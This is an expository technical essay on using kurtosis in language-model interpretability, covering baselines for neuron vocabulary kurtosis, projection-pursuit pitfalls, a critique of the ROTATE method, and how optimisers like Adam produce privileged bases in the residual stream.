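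If half the values in a list come from a zero-mean Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and half from a zero-mean Gaussian with standard deviation 3, the average square is $(1+9)/2 = 5$ and the average fourth power is $3(1+81)/2 = 123$, so the kurtosis is $123/25 = 4.92$. Each half on its own has a kurtosis of 3, and none of the values were learned.

In general, if each value is Gaussian with its own standard deviation $s$, then

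$$\kappa = 3\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[s^4]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]^2}.$$

If the entries in each row of a weight matrix are Gaussian with mean zero, the kurtosis of all the entries pooled together equals 3 only when every row has the same standard deviation, and otherwise it is larger. If one row in twenty has three times the standard deviation of the others, the kurtosis is 7.7. With a quarter of a million entries, that is several hundred standard errors above 3. Dividing each row by its own standard deviation before pooling removes the effect.

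Token scores have the same problem. A token's score is the dot product of the neuron's weights with the token's unembedding vector, so tokens with longer vectors get more widely spread scores. If half the token vectors were three times as long as the rest, even a randomly drawn neuron's scores would have a kurtosis of about 4.92 over the vocabulary.

### Products of random matrices

Multiplying two Gaussian matrices also produces excess kurtosis. Each entry of the product is a sum $\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j b_j$, where $k$ is the inner dimension. With standard Gaussian factors, its mean square is $k$ and its mean fourth power is $9k + 3k(k-1)$, which gives

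$$\kappa = 3 + \frac{6}{k}.$$

For the query-key product of an attention head in GPT-2 small, $k = 64$ and the excess kurtosis is 0.094. The product has 768 × 768 entries, so the naive standard error is 0.0064. An untrained head would therefore appear to depart from a Gaussian by about 15 standard errors.

The excess kurtosis again comes from unequal scales. Within one row of the product, every entry uses the same vector $a$, and the entries are Gaussian with a variance set by the length of $a$. That length varies between rows, so pooling them mixes Gaussians with different variances. The shared vectors also make the entries dependent, so the naive standard error is too small. Simulating the product is safer than correcting the standard error by formula.

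The simulation has to draw its factors from the distribution used to initialise the network. For independent entries with kurtosis $\kappa_a$ and $\kappa_b$, the excess kurtosis is $(\kappa_a\kappa_b - 3)/k$. Uniform entries have a kurtosis of 1.8, so for $k = 64$ the excess is only 0.004, which is less than one standard error. Simulating Gaussian factors for a network with uniform initialisation would therefore overestimate the excess kurtosis of the untrained network.

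### Choosing the direction after looking

Projection pursuit, which statisticians have studied since the 1970s, looks for a direction along which the projections of high-dimensional points are as far from Gaussian as possible. In a language model, the points are the token vectors, the direction is a neuron's weight vector, and the projections are the token scores.

Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian under mild conditions. Roughly, most points must have about the same length and most pairs must be nearly perpendicular, but the data can otherwise have any structure. A randomly drawn neuron should therefore have nearly Gaussian token scores even when training has thoroughly organised the unembedding, as long as the token vectors have similar lengths. So a trained neuron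 with very high kurtosis is probably not pointing in a random direction.

That argument works for a direction fixed in advance but not for one chosen because of its kurtosis, since a search can find rare directions even in noise. *Kurtosis-Based Projection Pursuit for Matrix-Valued Data* (Radojicic, Nordhausen and Virta, 2021) describes an extreme case from earlier work, in which the number of dimensions is at least the number of points minus one. For any two-dimensional pattern of points, some projection of the data then matches it.

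*Projection pursuit in high dimensions* (Bickel, Kur and Nadler, 2018) studies projections of pure Gaussian noise. If the dimension is negligible compared with the number of points, every projection looks Gaussian. If the dimension is far larger, a search can find a direction along which the projected points have any chosen distribution. When the two are comparable, only some non-Gaussian distributions can be found, and *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions* (Montanari and Zhou, 2022) gives inner and outer bounds on the set of distributions that can.

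A direction may exist and still be too hard to find. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I*, determine exactly which distributions a broad class of algorithms, including many gradient-based ones, can reach in Gaussian noise. For distributions considered up to sign, their answer describes a random walk with adjustable step sizes. Steps of constant size 1 produce a Gaussian. An algorithm can reach a distribution if some choice of step sizes $\sigma_t$ produces it while satisfying

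$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\sigma_t - 1)^2\right] \le \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

at every time $t$, where $\alpha$ is the number of points per dimension.

Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, so $\alpha \approx 31$ and the budget is only 0.032. That keeps most of the distribution close to Gaussian, but a few values can take up the whole budget, and kurtosis is very sensitive to them. The kurtosis is 8 if one value in 1,000 takes steps 6.7 times as long, and 38 if one in 10,000 takes steps 19 times as long.

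A direct construction shows how far this goes in a finite vocabulary. Fill a 128,000-by-4,096 unembedding with standard Gaussian noise and point the neuron straight at one token. That token's score is the length of its vector, about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, while every other score is an ordinary Gaussian value. The kurtosis is then approximately

$$\frac{3 + d^2/n}{(1 + d/n)^2} = \frac{3 + 131}{1.065} \approx 126.$$

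Each token in the vocabulary has one such direction. The extra term $d^2/n$ becomes large once the dimension exceeds the square root of the number of tokens, which is 358 here. Language models have dimensions far larger than that.

The reassuring theorems don't cover a search that maximises kurtosis, because they use other measures of distance from a Gaussian. Bickel and colleagues use the largest gap between cumulative distributions, which one score in 128,000 changes by less than 0.00001. *Wasserstein Projection Pursuit of Non-Gaussian Signals* (Mukherjee, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar, 2023) uses the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values must move to match a Gaussian. It proves that a search maximising this distance finds mostly genuine directions when there are enough points per dimension and the signal is clear enough.

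*Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (Grozavescu and Girolami, 2026) analyses a search for the *lowest* kurtosis and finds a similar failure. With enough noise dimensions, a direction containing no signal reaches the lowest kurtosis any data can have. Testing the chosen direction on fresh data exposes the mistake but doesn't help the search find the right direction. For an unembedding, an equivalent test would search with half the tokens and measure kurtosis on the other half. A direction aimed at a single token would fail this test, but one aimed at a family of related tokens would probably pass, even if the neuron had nothing to do with them.

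### Vocabulary kurtosis without a search

Each neuron in the feed-forward part of a transformer block has input weights, which determine when it fires, and output weights, which it adds to the residual stream. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva call the kurtosis of a neuron's token scores its vocabulary kurtosis. A neuron with high vocabulary kurtosis strongly affects a few tokens and hardly affects the rest.

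Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured this kurtosis in five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random seeds. They used cosine similarities between the output weights and the token vectors, which removes the unequal scales that differences in token vector length would cause. Some high-kurtosis neurons promote a coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, while others suppress a coherent set, such as tokens containing an opening parenthesis. Skewness, the third standardised moment, differs between the two kinds because promotion stretches the distribution upward and suppression downward.

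In all five copies, promoting neurons became more common from about the middle of the network onward, and suppressing neurons outnumbered them near the end. Five Pythia models showed largely the same pattern. Gurnee and colleagues used a kurtosis threshold of 10 to study skewness in the last four layers. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that threshold is hundreds of standard errors above 3, so sampling error can't explain kurtosis that high. Their main text has no random-direction baseline for vocabulary kurtosis, although it uses random baselines for other statistics. The change with depth partly makes up for this, because every layer uses the same unembedding, and an oddity of the unembedding alone would affect random directions in early and late layers equally.

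The same study contains an example of a false negative. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has the 15th largest weight norm in the model but the smallest variance in its effect on token scores. Its output weights are almost perpendicular to the unembedding. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at higher values, the model's predictions became less certain, while the ranking of the correct token barely changed. The neuron enlarges the final vector. The model then rescales that vector, which shrinks everything else in it. Vocabulary kurtosis could not reveal this function because it measures only the shape of the distribution of the neuron's direct effects on token scores, and those effects are nearly zero.

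*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) tested whether high kurtosis marks neurons that represent a single concept. The test used "concept vectors" identified in earlier work, which are neurons whose top tokens form a coherent theme and whose removal damages the model's knowledge of that theme. The median concept vector had higher kurtosis than about 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and about 95% in OLMo-7B.

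Sampling from the same layers rules out differences due to depth or the unembedding. The result is still partly circular, because a neuron counts as a concept vector partly for having a few related top tokens, which also makes a high kurtosis likely. At that percentile, roughly 1,100 of the 11,008 neurons in a typical Llama-2-7B layer would have a higher kurtosis than the median concept vector. Some of them may represent concepts that nobody has catalogued, but we can't identify those from kurtosis alone.

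Avrahamy and colleagues also tracked vocabulary kurtosis while OLMo-2 7B was trained on 4 trillion tokens. The median excess kurtosis was near zero at initialisation, as expected for random weights. It rose sharply early in training and then stabilised, and was highest around layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers. The near-zero starting value rules out the architecture and the initial distribution as causes, but the rise doesn't by itself show that the neurons changed in the relevant way. Training also changes the unembedding, and if token vectors became more unequal in length, the kurtosis of a random direction would rise too. As in GPT-2, the differences between layers are better evidence that the neurons are involved.

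### Turning neurons to raise their kurtosis

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Avrahamy and colleagues suggest that such a neuron is a mixture of directions that each have a high vocabulary kurtosis, and their method, ROTATE, tries to recover them. Starting from a neuron's weight vector $w$, it searches for a vector $v$ of the same length that minimises

$$-\lambda \log\left(1 + \text{excess kurtosis of } v\text{'s token scores}\right) + 1 - \cos(v, w).$$

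The first term rewards kurtosis and the second penalises rotating away from the neuron's direction. ROTATE then masks the tokens with the most extreme scores, so that the next search has to find a different vector, and repeats this 50 times. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting vectors vocabulary channels. For one neuron in Gemma-2-2B, one channel's top tokens are forms of "ride" and another's are forms of "platform".

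The rotation doesn't limit where $v$ can point, because a reflection can turn $w$ into any other vector of the same length. Only the penalty keeps the search near the neuron, and it isn't enough when the weights are random. With the random unembedding from the earlier example and $\lambda = 0.3$, one of the three values that Avrahamy and colleagues tried, the objective starts near 0. Turning $v$ about 54 degrees toward an arbitrary token raises the kurtosis above 50 and lowers the objective to about −0.79. The best solution is therefore a direction that singles out a token unrelated to the neuron.

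The real channels seem to be about as far from their neurons. In the best-scoring setting of the paper's parameter search, two channels of the same neuron had an average absolute cosine of 0.22. If they share only their component along $w$, each has a cosine of about 0.47 with $w$, or an angle of 62 degrees. The paper reports that the channels together reconstruct the neuron with a cosine above 0.95. But the sum of fifty vectors at this angle would have a cosine of about 0.97 with $w$ even if their other components pointed in random directions, because those components would largely cancel.

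#### Glitch tokens

In practice, the search often failed because it kept converging on glitch tokens, which rarely appeared in the model's training data and whose vectors have extreme lengths. A token's contribution to the fourth moment grows with the fourth power of its score, so a vector twice as long as the others contributes 16 times as much when the neuron points in its direction. Directions toward glitch tokens therefore have very high kurtosis, even though they have no useful meaning.

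Avrahamy and colleagues first masked a list of known glitch tokens. This removes the worst cases but leaves smaller differences in vector length among the remaining tokens, because ROTATE uses raw scores. Using cosines, as Gurnee and colleagues do, would remove those differences too, but a direction aimed at a single ordinary token would still score highly.

#### Do the channels describe the neuron?

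To test a channel, Avrahamy and colleagues gave a language model the channel's top 50 tokens and best-matching texts, and asked for a description. They then used another prompt to generate, from the description, 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 unrelated ones. They counted the channel as faithful if the neuron responded significantly more to the first group (p < 0.05). The table compares the share of faithful channels with the results of the better of two methods based on sparse autoencoders and of the paper's random baseline.

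| Model and layer | ROTATE | Best sparse autoencoder method | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

If the description had no effect on the neuron's response, about 5% of channels would pass. The random baseline passes far more often, so comparing ROTATE with the nominal 5% would have exaggerated its success. The gap between ROTATE and the random baseline is still large, which rules out the possibility that any plausible-sounding description would do equally well.

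The paper doesn't show that maximising kurtosis was necessary. A text that matches a vector 62 degrees from the neuron will tend to activate the neuron, because the vector and the neuron share a component, and the description is based partly on such texts. The paper lacks a comparison with vectors tilted by the same angle in random directions and described in the same way. Its closest alternatives are a method that repeatedly takes the neuron's own top tokens and FastICA, an older algorithm that also searches for high kurtosis. The first scored 0.10 on 20 Gemma neurons, and FastICA scored 0.25 on 40. Both are useful comparisons, but neither keeps the angle fixed.

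A second test checked whether the channels cover the range of texts that activate a neuron. For each text, a language model had to pick the description of the best-matching channel from a list that also included four descriptions from other neurons. It picked correctly 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 49% for the sparse autoencoder methods and 20% by chance. The neuron determines which texts enter the test, but the correct answer depends only on how well the text matches the channel.

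The rank of the channel tokens in the neuron's own projection raises a further doubt. For 20 Gemma neurons, the channels' top tokens had a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that ROTATE finds tokens that the raw projection never reaches. However, tokens chosen at random would have a median rank of about 128,000, so a search that found tokens unrelated to the neuron would produce a similar median. The channel tokens do have some connection to the neuron, since 2.9% of them are in its top 200, compared with 0.08% expected by chance. A median near the middle could also come from a mixture of tokens that the neuron scores very high and very low.

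#### Ablations

Avrahamy and colleagues assigned each of a neuron's top 1,000 texts to the channel it matched best. Removing that channel from the neuron's input weights brought its activation on the text close to zero, while removing a different channel left it almost unchanged. This comparison rules out the possibility that removing any direction would lower the activation in the same way.

Some of this contrast arises because each text is assigned to the channel it matches best, so removing that channel is bound to reduce the response more than removing another. With 50 random tilts of 62 degrees and inputs spread evenly in all directions, removing the assigned tilt would cut the neuron's input score by roughly half, and removing another would cut it by about a fifth. This difference is the right baseline, rather than zero, and the reported contrast exceeds it, so the ablation does support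 the channels.

On the output side, the researchers inserted the neuron's output weights into the model in place of a token's vector and prompted the model to repeat the token. Removing a channel made its top 50 tokens 87% to 90% rarer in the generated text, while removing a different channel made them 14% to 24% more common on average. The tokens' frequency before the removal is stronger evidence than the drop, because subtracting a direction lowers the scores of the tokens it promotes. For one channel, with tokens such as "wasn't" and "didn't", that frequency was about 18%. Fifty arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 256,000 would almost never appear, so this channel reflects something the neuron's weights do promote.

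#### Restarts and the missing control

ROTATE starts each search from a random point, so Avrahamy and colleagues ran it four times on each of 50 neurons. Matched channels from different runs had an 80% overlap in their top tokens and an average cosine similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.22 between different channels of one neuron. They infer that the channels are real structures in the weights, not artefacts of a particular optimisation run.

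The second half of that conclusion is sound, but the first needs a different experiment because all four runs used the same neuron and unembedding. If the unembedding contains a tight cluster of vectors for "ride", "Ride" and "riding", directions toward that cluster will have high kurtosis in every run, whether or not the neuron has anything to do with riding. The runs would agree even if the unembedding were fixed noise, since a good optimiser could keep returning to the same few tokens. The coherence of a channel's top tokens has the same weakness, because related tokens have similar vectors and any direction that points at one will also score the others highly.

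Avrahamy and colleagues do not report running ROTATE from random vectors against the trained unembedding. This control would replace only the neuron's weights, keeping the token clusters, the unequal lengths, the masking and the penalty. If random vectors produced channels with equally high kurtosis and equally coherent tokens, those two properties would reflect the vocabulary rather than the neuron. The faithfulness scores and ablations could still favour real neurons, but they would be the only remaining evidence.

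## Random rotation as a test of basis alignment

A random rotation is the natural null model for claims about coordinate axes because it preserves all lengths and angles. The test applies the same uniformly random rotation to every vector, so any statistic that changes must depend on the axes. A set of axes that differs statistically from randomly chosen ones is called a privileged basis.

A vector with 1,280 coordinates, one equal to 20 and the rest drawn from a standard Gaussian, has a kurtosis of about 75. A random rotation spreads the 20 over all the coordinates, adding roughly $20/\sqrt{1280} \approx 0.56$ to each, and the kurtosis falls to about 3.

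An identity in *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) helps to explain where the kurtosis goes. If each row of $X$ holds the activations for one input, then

$$\sum_{j}(X^\top X)_{jj}^2+\sum_{i\neq j}(X^\top X)_{ij}^2=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}(XX^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2 .$$

The right-hand side contains only dot products between inputs, which a rotation doesn't change. The first term on the left is large when a few coordinates are much bigger than the rest, and the second is large when coordinates vary together. If two inputs both have activations (2, 0), the terms are 64 and 0. After a 45-degree rotation, both inputs are (1.41, 1.41) and the terms are 32 and 32. The paper divides the first term by a constant and calls the result kurtosis, although this measure compares the sizes of whole coordinates rather than single entries.

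### Where the rotation symmetry holds and where it breaks

A short calculation shows why rotating a transformer's residual stream need not change the model's behaviour. Suppose a layer reads the stream $h$ through a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and writes back through $W_{\text{out}}$. Choose any rotation $R$ and set

$$h' = Rh, \qquad W_{\text{in}}' = W_{\text{in}}R^\top, \qquad W_{\text{out}}' = RW_{\text{out}} .$$

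Then $W_{\text{in}}'h' = W_{\text{in}}R^\top Rh = W_{\text{in}}h$, so the layer computes the same result as before and writes it in the rotated coordinates. If the embedding and unembedding are rotated in the same way, the model's predictions don't change, even though its coordinates do.

The argument doesn't apply inside a feed-forward layer, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves alone, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again.

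Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether later layers could learn to undo such a rotation. In an image classifier with 92% accuracy, they rotated the values entering a layer's nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the layers after it. As they repeated this through the network, the error rose about as much as if they had left the frozen layers at random weights, so the neurons' axes mattered to the function.

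The nonlinearity can also create the alignment. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) built small autoencoders whose activation function acted along chosen directions, for example 48 directions in a layer of 24 neurons. The activations clustered around those directions, not the neurons' own axes, and only after training. Bird used plain gradient descent with momentum and no normalisation, so the activation function is the likely cause.

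The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, but two other parts of a transformer can single out its axes. One is LayerNorm, which rescales the stream before each layer uses it. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor.

The optimiser can also favour particular axes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the weights rotates the path of training. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size, so its path depends on the axes in which the computer stores the weights. For a first gradient of (3, 1), SGD moves along (3, 1), but Adam moves along (1, 1). If we rotated the axes so that the gradient lay along one of them, Adam would move along the gradient too.

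### The measured excess and its disappearance

Tim Dettmers reported that a few residual-stream coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why such large values should line up with the axes. They found the same effect in a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional stream. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in a test batch of 128 sequences.

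That threshold is arbitrary, so they looked for a statistic with a known value under the null. If the axes are arbitrary, each feature should point in a random direction, and its coordinates should look like independent Gaussian numbers, as they do for the singular vectors of a random matrix. A sum of Gaussians is also Gaussian, so the activation vector for one token, which is a sum of features, should have a kurtosis of about 3 across its coordinates.

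A kurtosis well above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, because features aligned with the axes could have Gaussian activations. Averaging over many tokens also helps less than it seems to, because if one direction dominates every token's vector, every token's kurtosis depends on how that same direction happens to lie relative to the axes.

The measured kurtosis was far above 3 across the layers. When Elhage and colleagues applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3. The heavy tails therefore came from how the vectors aligned with the original axes, not from how they were arranged relative to one another.

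Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the heavy tails. They replaced LayerNorm with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and has a single learned scale, so it works the same way in every rotated basis. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its tails were, if anything, heavier. They also tested whether the cause could be that computers add numbers of very different sizes inaccurately, which would make it useful to keep large features in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model's weights changed the loss by much less than it varies between training runs.

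#### Training with shared and independent rotations

Precision could still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In the first, every layer used the same rotation, so all layers computed in one basis while the stream carried information in another. In the second, every read and write had its own rotation. The rotations did not limit what could be learned, and both models reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary model.

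| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis where the layers compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | far above 3 | same basis as the stream |
| Shared rotation | almost exactly 3 | about as heavy-tailed as the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | almost exactly 3 | slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

In the shared-rotation model, the heavy tails moved to the basis in which the layers compute, but with independent rotations they almost disappeared. A single layer can therefore produce only a small alignment, and the large outliers appear when many layers align with the same axes.

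We would expect this result if Adam were responsible. Adam treats each stored weight separately, so it favours the axes in which the layers' weight matrices are written. With a shared rotation, all the layers have the same favoured axes, but these differ from the stream's. With independent rotations, each layer has different favoured axes, so the layers' effects can't add up in any single coordinate. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam for this reason but said they had not proved it, because they had only eliminated the alternatives.

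### Changing the optimiser

The direct test is to train the same model with Adam and with SGD. In a 12-million-parameter language model trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 under Adam but stayed near 0 throughout training under SGD with momentum, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Using SGD changes how the optimiser treats axes, but it also makes transformers train far more slowly. To separate the two effects, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) introduced OrthoAdam in *From Attention to Activation*. OrthoAdam rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in those coordinates and rotates the step back. The team compared optimisers on versions of GPT-2 with 130 million parameters. Some used a softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator, which lets an attention head attend to nothing.

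| Optimiser | Softmax | Normalisation scale | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | modified | single | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | modified | single | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | modified | single | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | modified | single | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | modified | single | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | ordinary | single | 323.0 | 27.3 |
| Adam | modified | one per coordinate | 230.4 | 26.6 |
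| OrthoAdam | modified | one per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |

The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others. RMSProp also produced outliers. It divides by gradient size as Adam does but keeps no running average of the gradient, so the division alone is enough to produce them. The most informative comparison is between Adam and OrthoAdam, which rotates the optimiser's axes, in otherwise identical models. The rotation reduced kurtosis from 140 to 3 and hardly changed perplexity.

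The last rows show that Adam is not the only cause. With a separate learned scale for each coordinate, OrthoAdam's kurtosis was even higher than Adam's. These scales also single out the axes, so they may be a second sufficient cause. That would explain why Elhage and colleagues saw no improvement when they removed the scales but kept Adam. When either of two causes is sufficient, removing only one changes little, so an experiment that removes them one at a time can wrongly suggest that neither is a cause.

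The role of the softmax is harder to explain. In a Llama-style model of the same size, the average kurtosis, excluding the first token, was 169.5 with OrthoAdam alone and 170.0 with Adam. It fell to 6.9 only when Kaul and colleagues also modified the softmax. Softmax compares tokens with one another and doesn't act on the stream's coordinates, so the rotation argument doesn't explain why modifying it would lower the kurtosis.

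Kurtosis is also a poor way to compare models of different widths, because the kurtosis of $d$ numbers can't exceed about $d-2$, which it reaches when a single value dominates. In ordinary GPT-2 models whose streams have 512, 768, 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions, Kaul and colleagues found an average first-token kurtosis of 314, 515, 820 and 1,657, respectively. The kurtosis rose fivefold, but as a share of the maximum it rose only from 62% to 81%.

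#### Other rotated optimisers

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) gives further evidence that Adam's coordinate-wise updates contribute to outlier features. It compares AdamW, a common version of Adam, with SOAP, which applies a similar method in rotated coordinates. Whether outlier features emerged depended on which optimiser was used, regardless of batch size. The activations of different inputs were more alike under the rotated optimisers, which increases the right-hand side of the identity above. The activations still had lower kurtosis, because correlations between coordinates made up more of the total.

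Switching optimisers after pretraining has much less effect. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) fine-tuned models on eight benchmarks with Adam and with Muon, an optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four benchmarks, slightly lower with Adam on two and practically equal on two. This is unsurprising if pretraining creates the alignment, since an optimiser with no preferred axes would not be expected to remove it.

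#### A by-product of training

Training does align the residual stream with its coordinate basis, but transformers trained without this alignment predict text about as well, so it seems to be largely a by-product of how the optimiser works. Even if a coordinate stands out far beyond the rotation null, a researcher can't infer that the network needed a special coordinate for some concept.

Adam does worse after some rotations, but it may well benefit from treating some groups of weights differently without benefiting from the particular axes of the residual stream. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that random rotations of the parameter space make Adam train transformers less well, but that some structured rotations preserve or improve its performance. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise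 Adaptivity* (2024) reports a significant loss of performance for a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 after rotation. That experiment permuted and mixed all 125 million weights, including weights from different layers, whereas the stream rotations mixed only the coordinates of one vector.

Even if the alignment is a by-product, it can still affect the finished model. When Kaul and colleagues rounded the weights of an ordinary 130-million-parameter GPT-2 to 4 bits, its perplexity rose from 22.9 to 679.9. When the model was trained with OrthoAdam and the modified softmax instead, the same rounding raised perplexity only from 22.8 to 24.0.

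### Do the same axes appear in other models?

Kurtosis shows that some coordinates are unusual, but not whether they carry the same information in different models. To test whether they do, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied 12 language models from six families in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They ran the same sentences through two models and matched each coordinate of one with the most strongly correlated coordinate of the other. They then measured the average correlation of the matched pairs on held-out sentences. If the axes were arbitrary, randomly rotating those of one model would leave this average unchanged.

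It fell from 0.27 to 0.25. The team repeated the test with brain scans of people reading the same sentences, looking for the coordinate that best predicted activity in each small region of the brain's language network. They also looked for coordinates that tracked linguistic features, such as whether a sentence was grammatical or how pleasant people find a word.

| What the axes had to match | Average advantage over rotated axes | Cases favouring the original axes |
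|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, first experiment | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, second experiment | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The advantages are small but consistent. Those in the first row are somewhat less certain than they look from the counts, because all 12 comparisons involve Pythia-160M and a quirk of that model could affect every one.

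Outliers could also give the original axes an advantage over rotated ones, even if the original axes aren't meaningful. If one coordinate is enormous, a rotation mixes it into every other coordinate, and the rotated axes become near copies of one another. De Varda and colleagues excluded the first token, and the last one when it was punctuation or a special token, because their huge activations had inflated the results. They also standardised each coordinate, which guards against the remaining outliers if done before the rotation.

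Training accounts for most of the effect. In pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, the average advantage was 0.003 before training, not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 by the end. The largest increase came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 steps. A linear readout of the linguistic features also concentrated its weights on fewer coordinates in the original basis than in rotated ones.

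De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may also cause this result. Feed-forward neurons have natural axes because of their nonlinearity, and different models can learn similar neurons. If a stream coordinate receives most of its input from a few such neurons, it may behave like them. Running the same matching test on models trained with OrthoAdam would show whether the shared axes disappear along with the outliers.

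#### How far the axes are from the best rotation

The team also searched for the rotation that gave the best match and tested it on held-out data, where it matched better than the original axes for every model and target. Across all the language-responsive parts of the brain, the average correlations in the first experiment were 0.037 for randomly rotated axes, 0.044 for the original axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. The average for the original axes was therefore about a third of the way from the random average to the best, and the fraction was similar in the second experiment.

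For linguistic features, a single rotation chosen for all the tasks together reached average correlations between about 0.58 and 0.78. These scores are easier to reach than they look, because the tasks contain only 23 separate targets and the models have at least 768 coordinates, so a rotation can easily point one axis at each target. The high scores show that the features have linear directions, and the original axes' lower scores show that these directions mostly don't align with those axes.

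### Why random networks can match better than trained ones

Brown and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-20 image classifiers from different random seeds and matched their neurons one to one to maximise the total correlation. For all but the narrowest networks, two random networks seem to have matched better than two trained ones. The researchers took this as evidence against the idea that training leads networks to the same neurons.

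Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, compared ResNet-20 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and found that the networks' neurons matched better in the original basis than after a rotation. The same was true when the networks had different architectures or were trained on different sets of photographs.

These results are compatible because they use different nulls. Brown and colleagues tested whether training improves the match, while Khosla and Williams tested whether the original axes match better than rotated ones. Random networks can match well because their neurons apply similar random filters to the same images, and a wide network offers many candidates for each match. Training could lower the average match by making neurons more specialised, and the original axes could still match better than rotated ones.

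In the four larger Pythia sizes that de Varda and colleagues tracked, the match between seeds peaked after about 500 to 2,000 steps, then dropped and only partly recovered, but its advantage over rotated axes grew over training as a whole. A researcher who measured only the advantage would miss the drop, and one who looked only at the match might think the models' axes were drifting apart.

Image classifiers have a nonlinearity at every layer, so even untrained ones may match better in their original basis than in a rotated one. The rotation test of Khosla and Williams therefore shows that the axes are special but can't show that training made them so. In the language models, the original basis had almost no advantage before training, which rules out most of the contribution from the architecture alone.

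Networks can also share axes because they share weights. Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of a trained network into a new one, froze them and trained the rest from scratch. This made the neurons in the two networks match much better.

### A near-uniform rotation between seeds

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds and concluded that their residual streams differ by an essentially uniform random rotation. For each pair of models and each site in the network, McCann fitted the orthogonal matrix $R$ that best mapped one model's activations onto the other's. The average distance of $R$ from the identity matrix was 31.99, almost exactly the $\sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32.00$ expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. The eigenvalues of $R$ were also consistent with a random rotation, with a p-value of about 1.

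Neither result shows whether the two models share axes. The order of the coordinates is arbitrary, so two models with identical axes would still differ by a random reordering. A random reordering of 512 coordinates has an average distance from the identity of about 31.97. Its eigenvalues are spread almost evenly around the unit circle, and their Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from the random-rotation prediction is typically around 0.01. For a single matrix, rejection at the 5% level requires a distance of about 0.06. Both results would therefore be consistent with a random rotation even if the two models' axes matched perfectly.

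In a third comparison, which does bear on the axes, McCann looked for the reordering closest to $R$ and found a distance of 29.6, about 7% less than 32 and no smaller than for a random matrix. This rules out any close one-to-one correspondence between the models' axes, but the comparison is not very sensitive to a weak or partial one. If ten of the 512 axes matched perfectly and the others stayed random, the distance would fall only to about 29.3. The small advantage that de Varda and colleagues measured could easily exist even when the rotation looks almost uniform.

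The two papers agree that most of what the models have in common doesn't lie along their axes. For example, McCann found that at most sites, a sparse autoencoder trained on one seed reconstructed another seed's activations worse than a constant would. After a single fitted rotation, it explained 85% to 99% of their variance.

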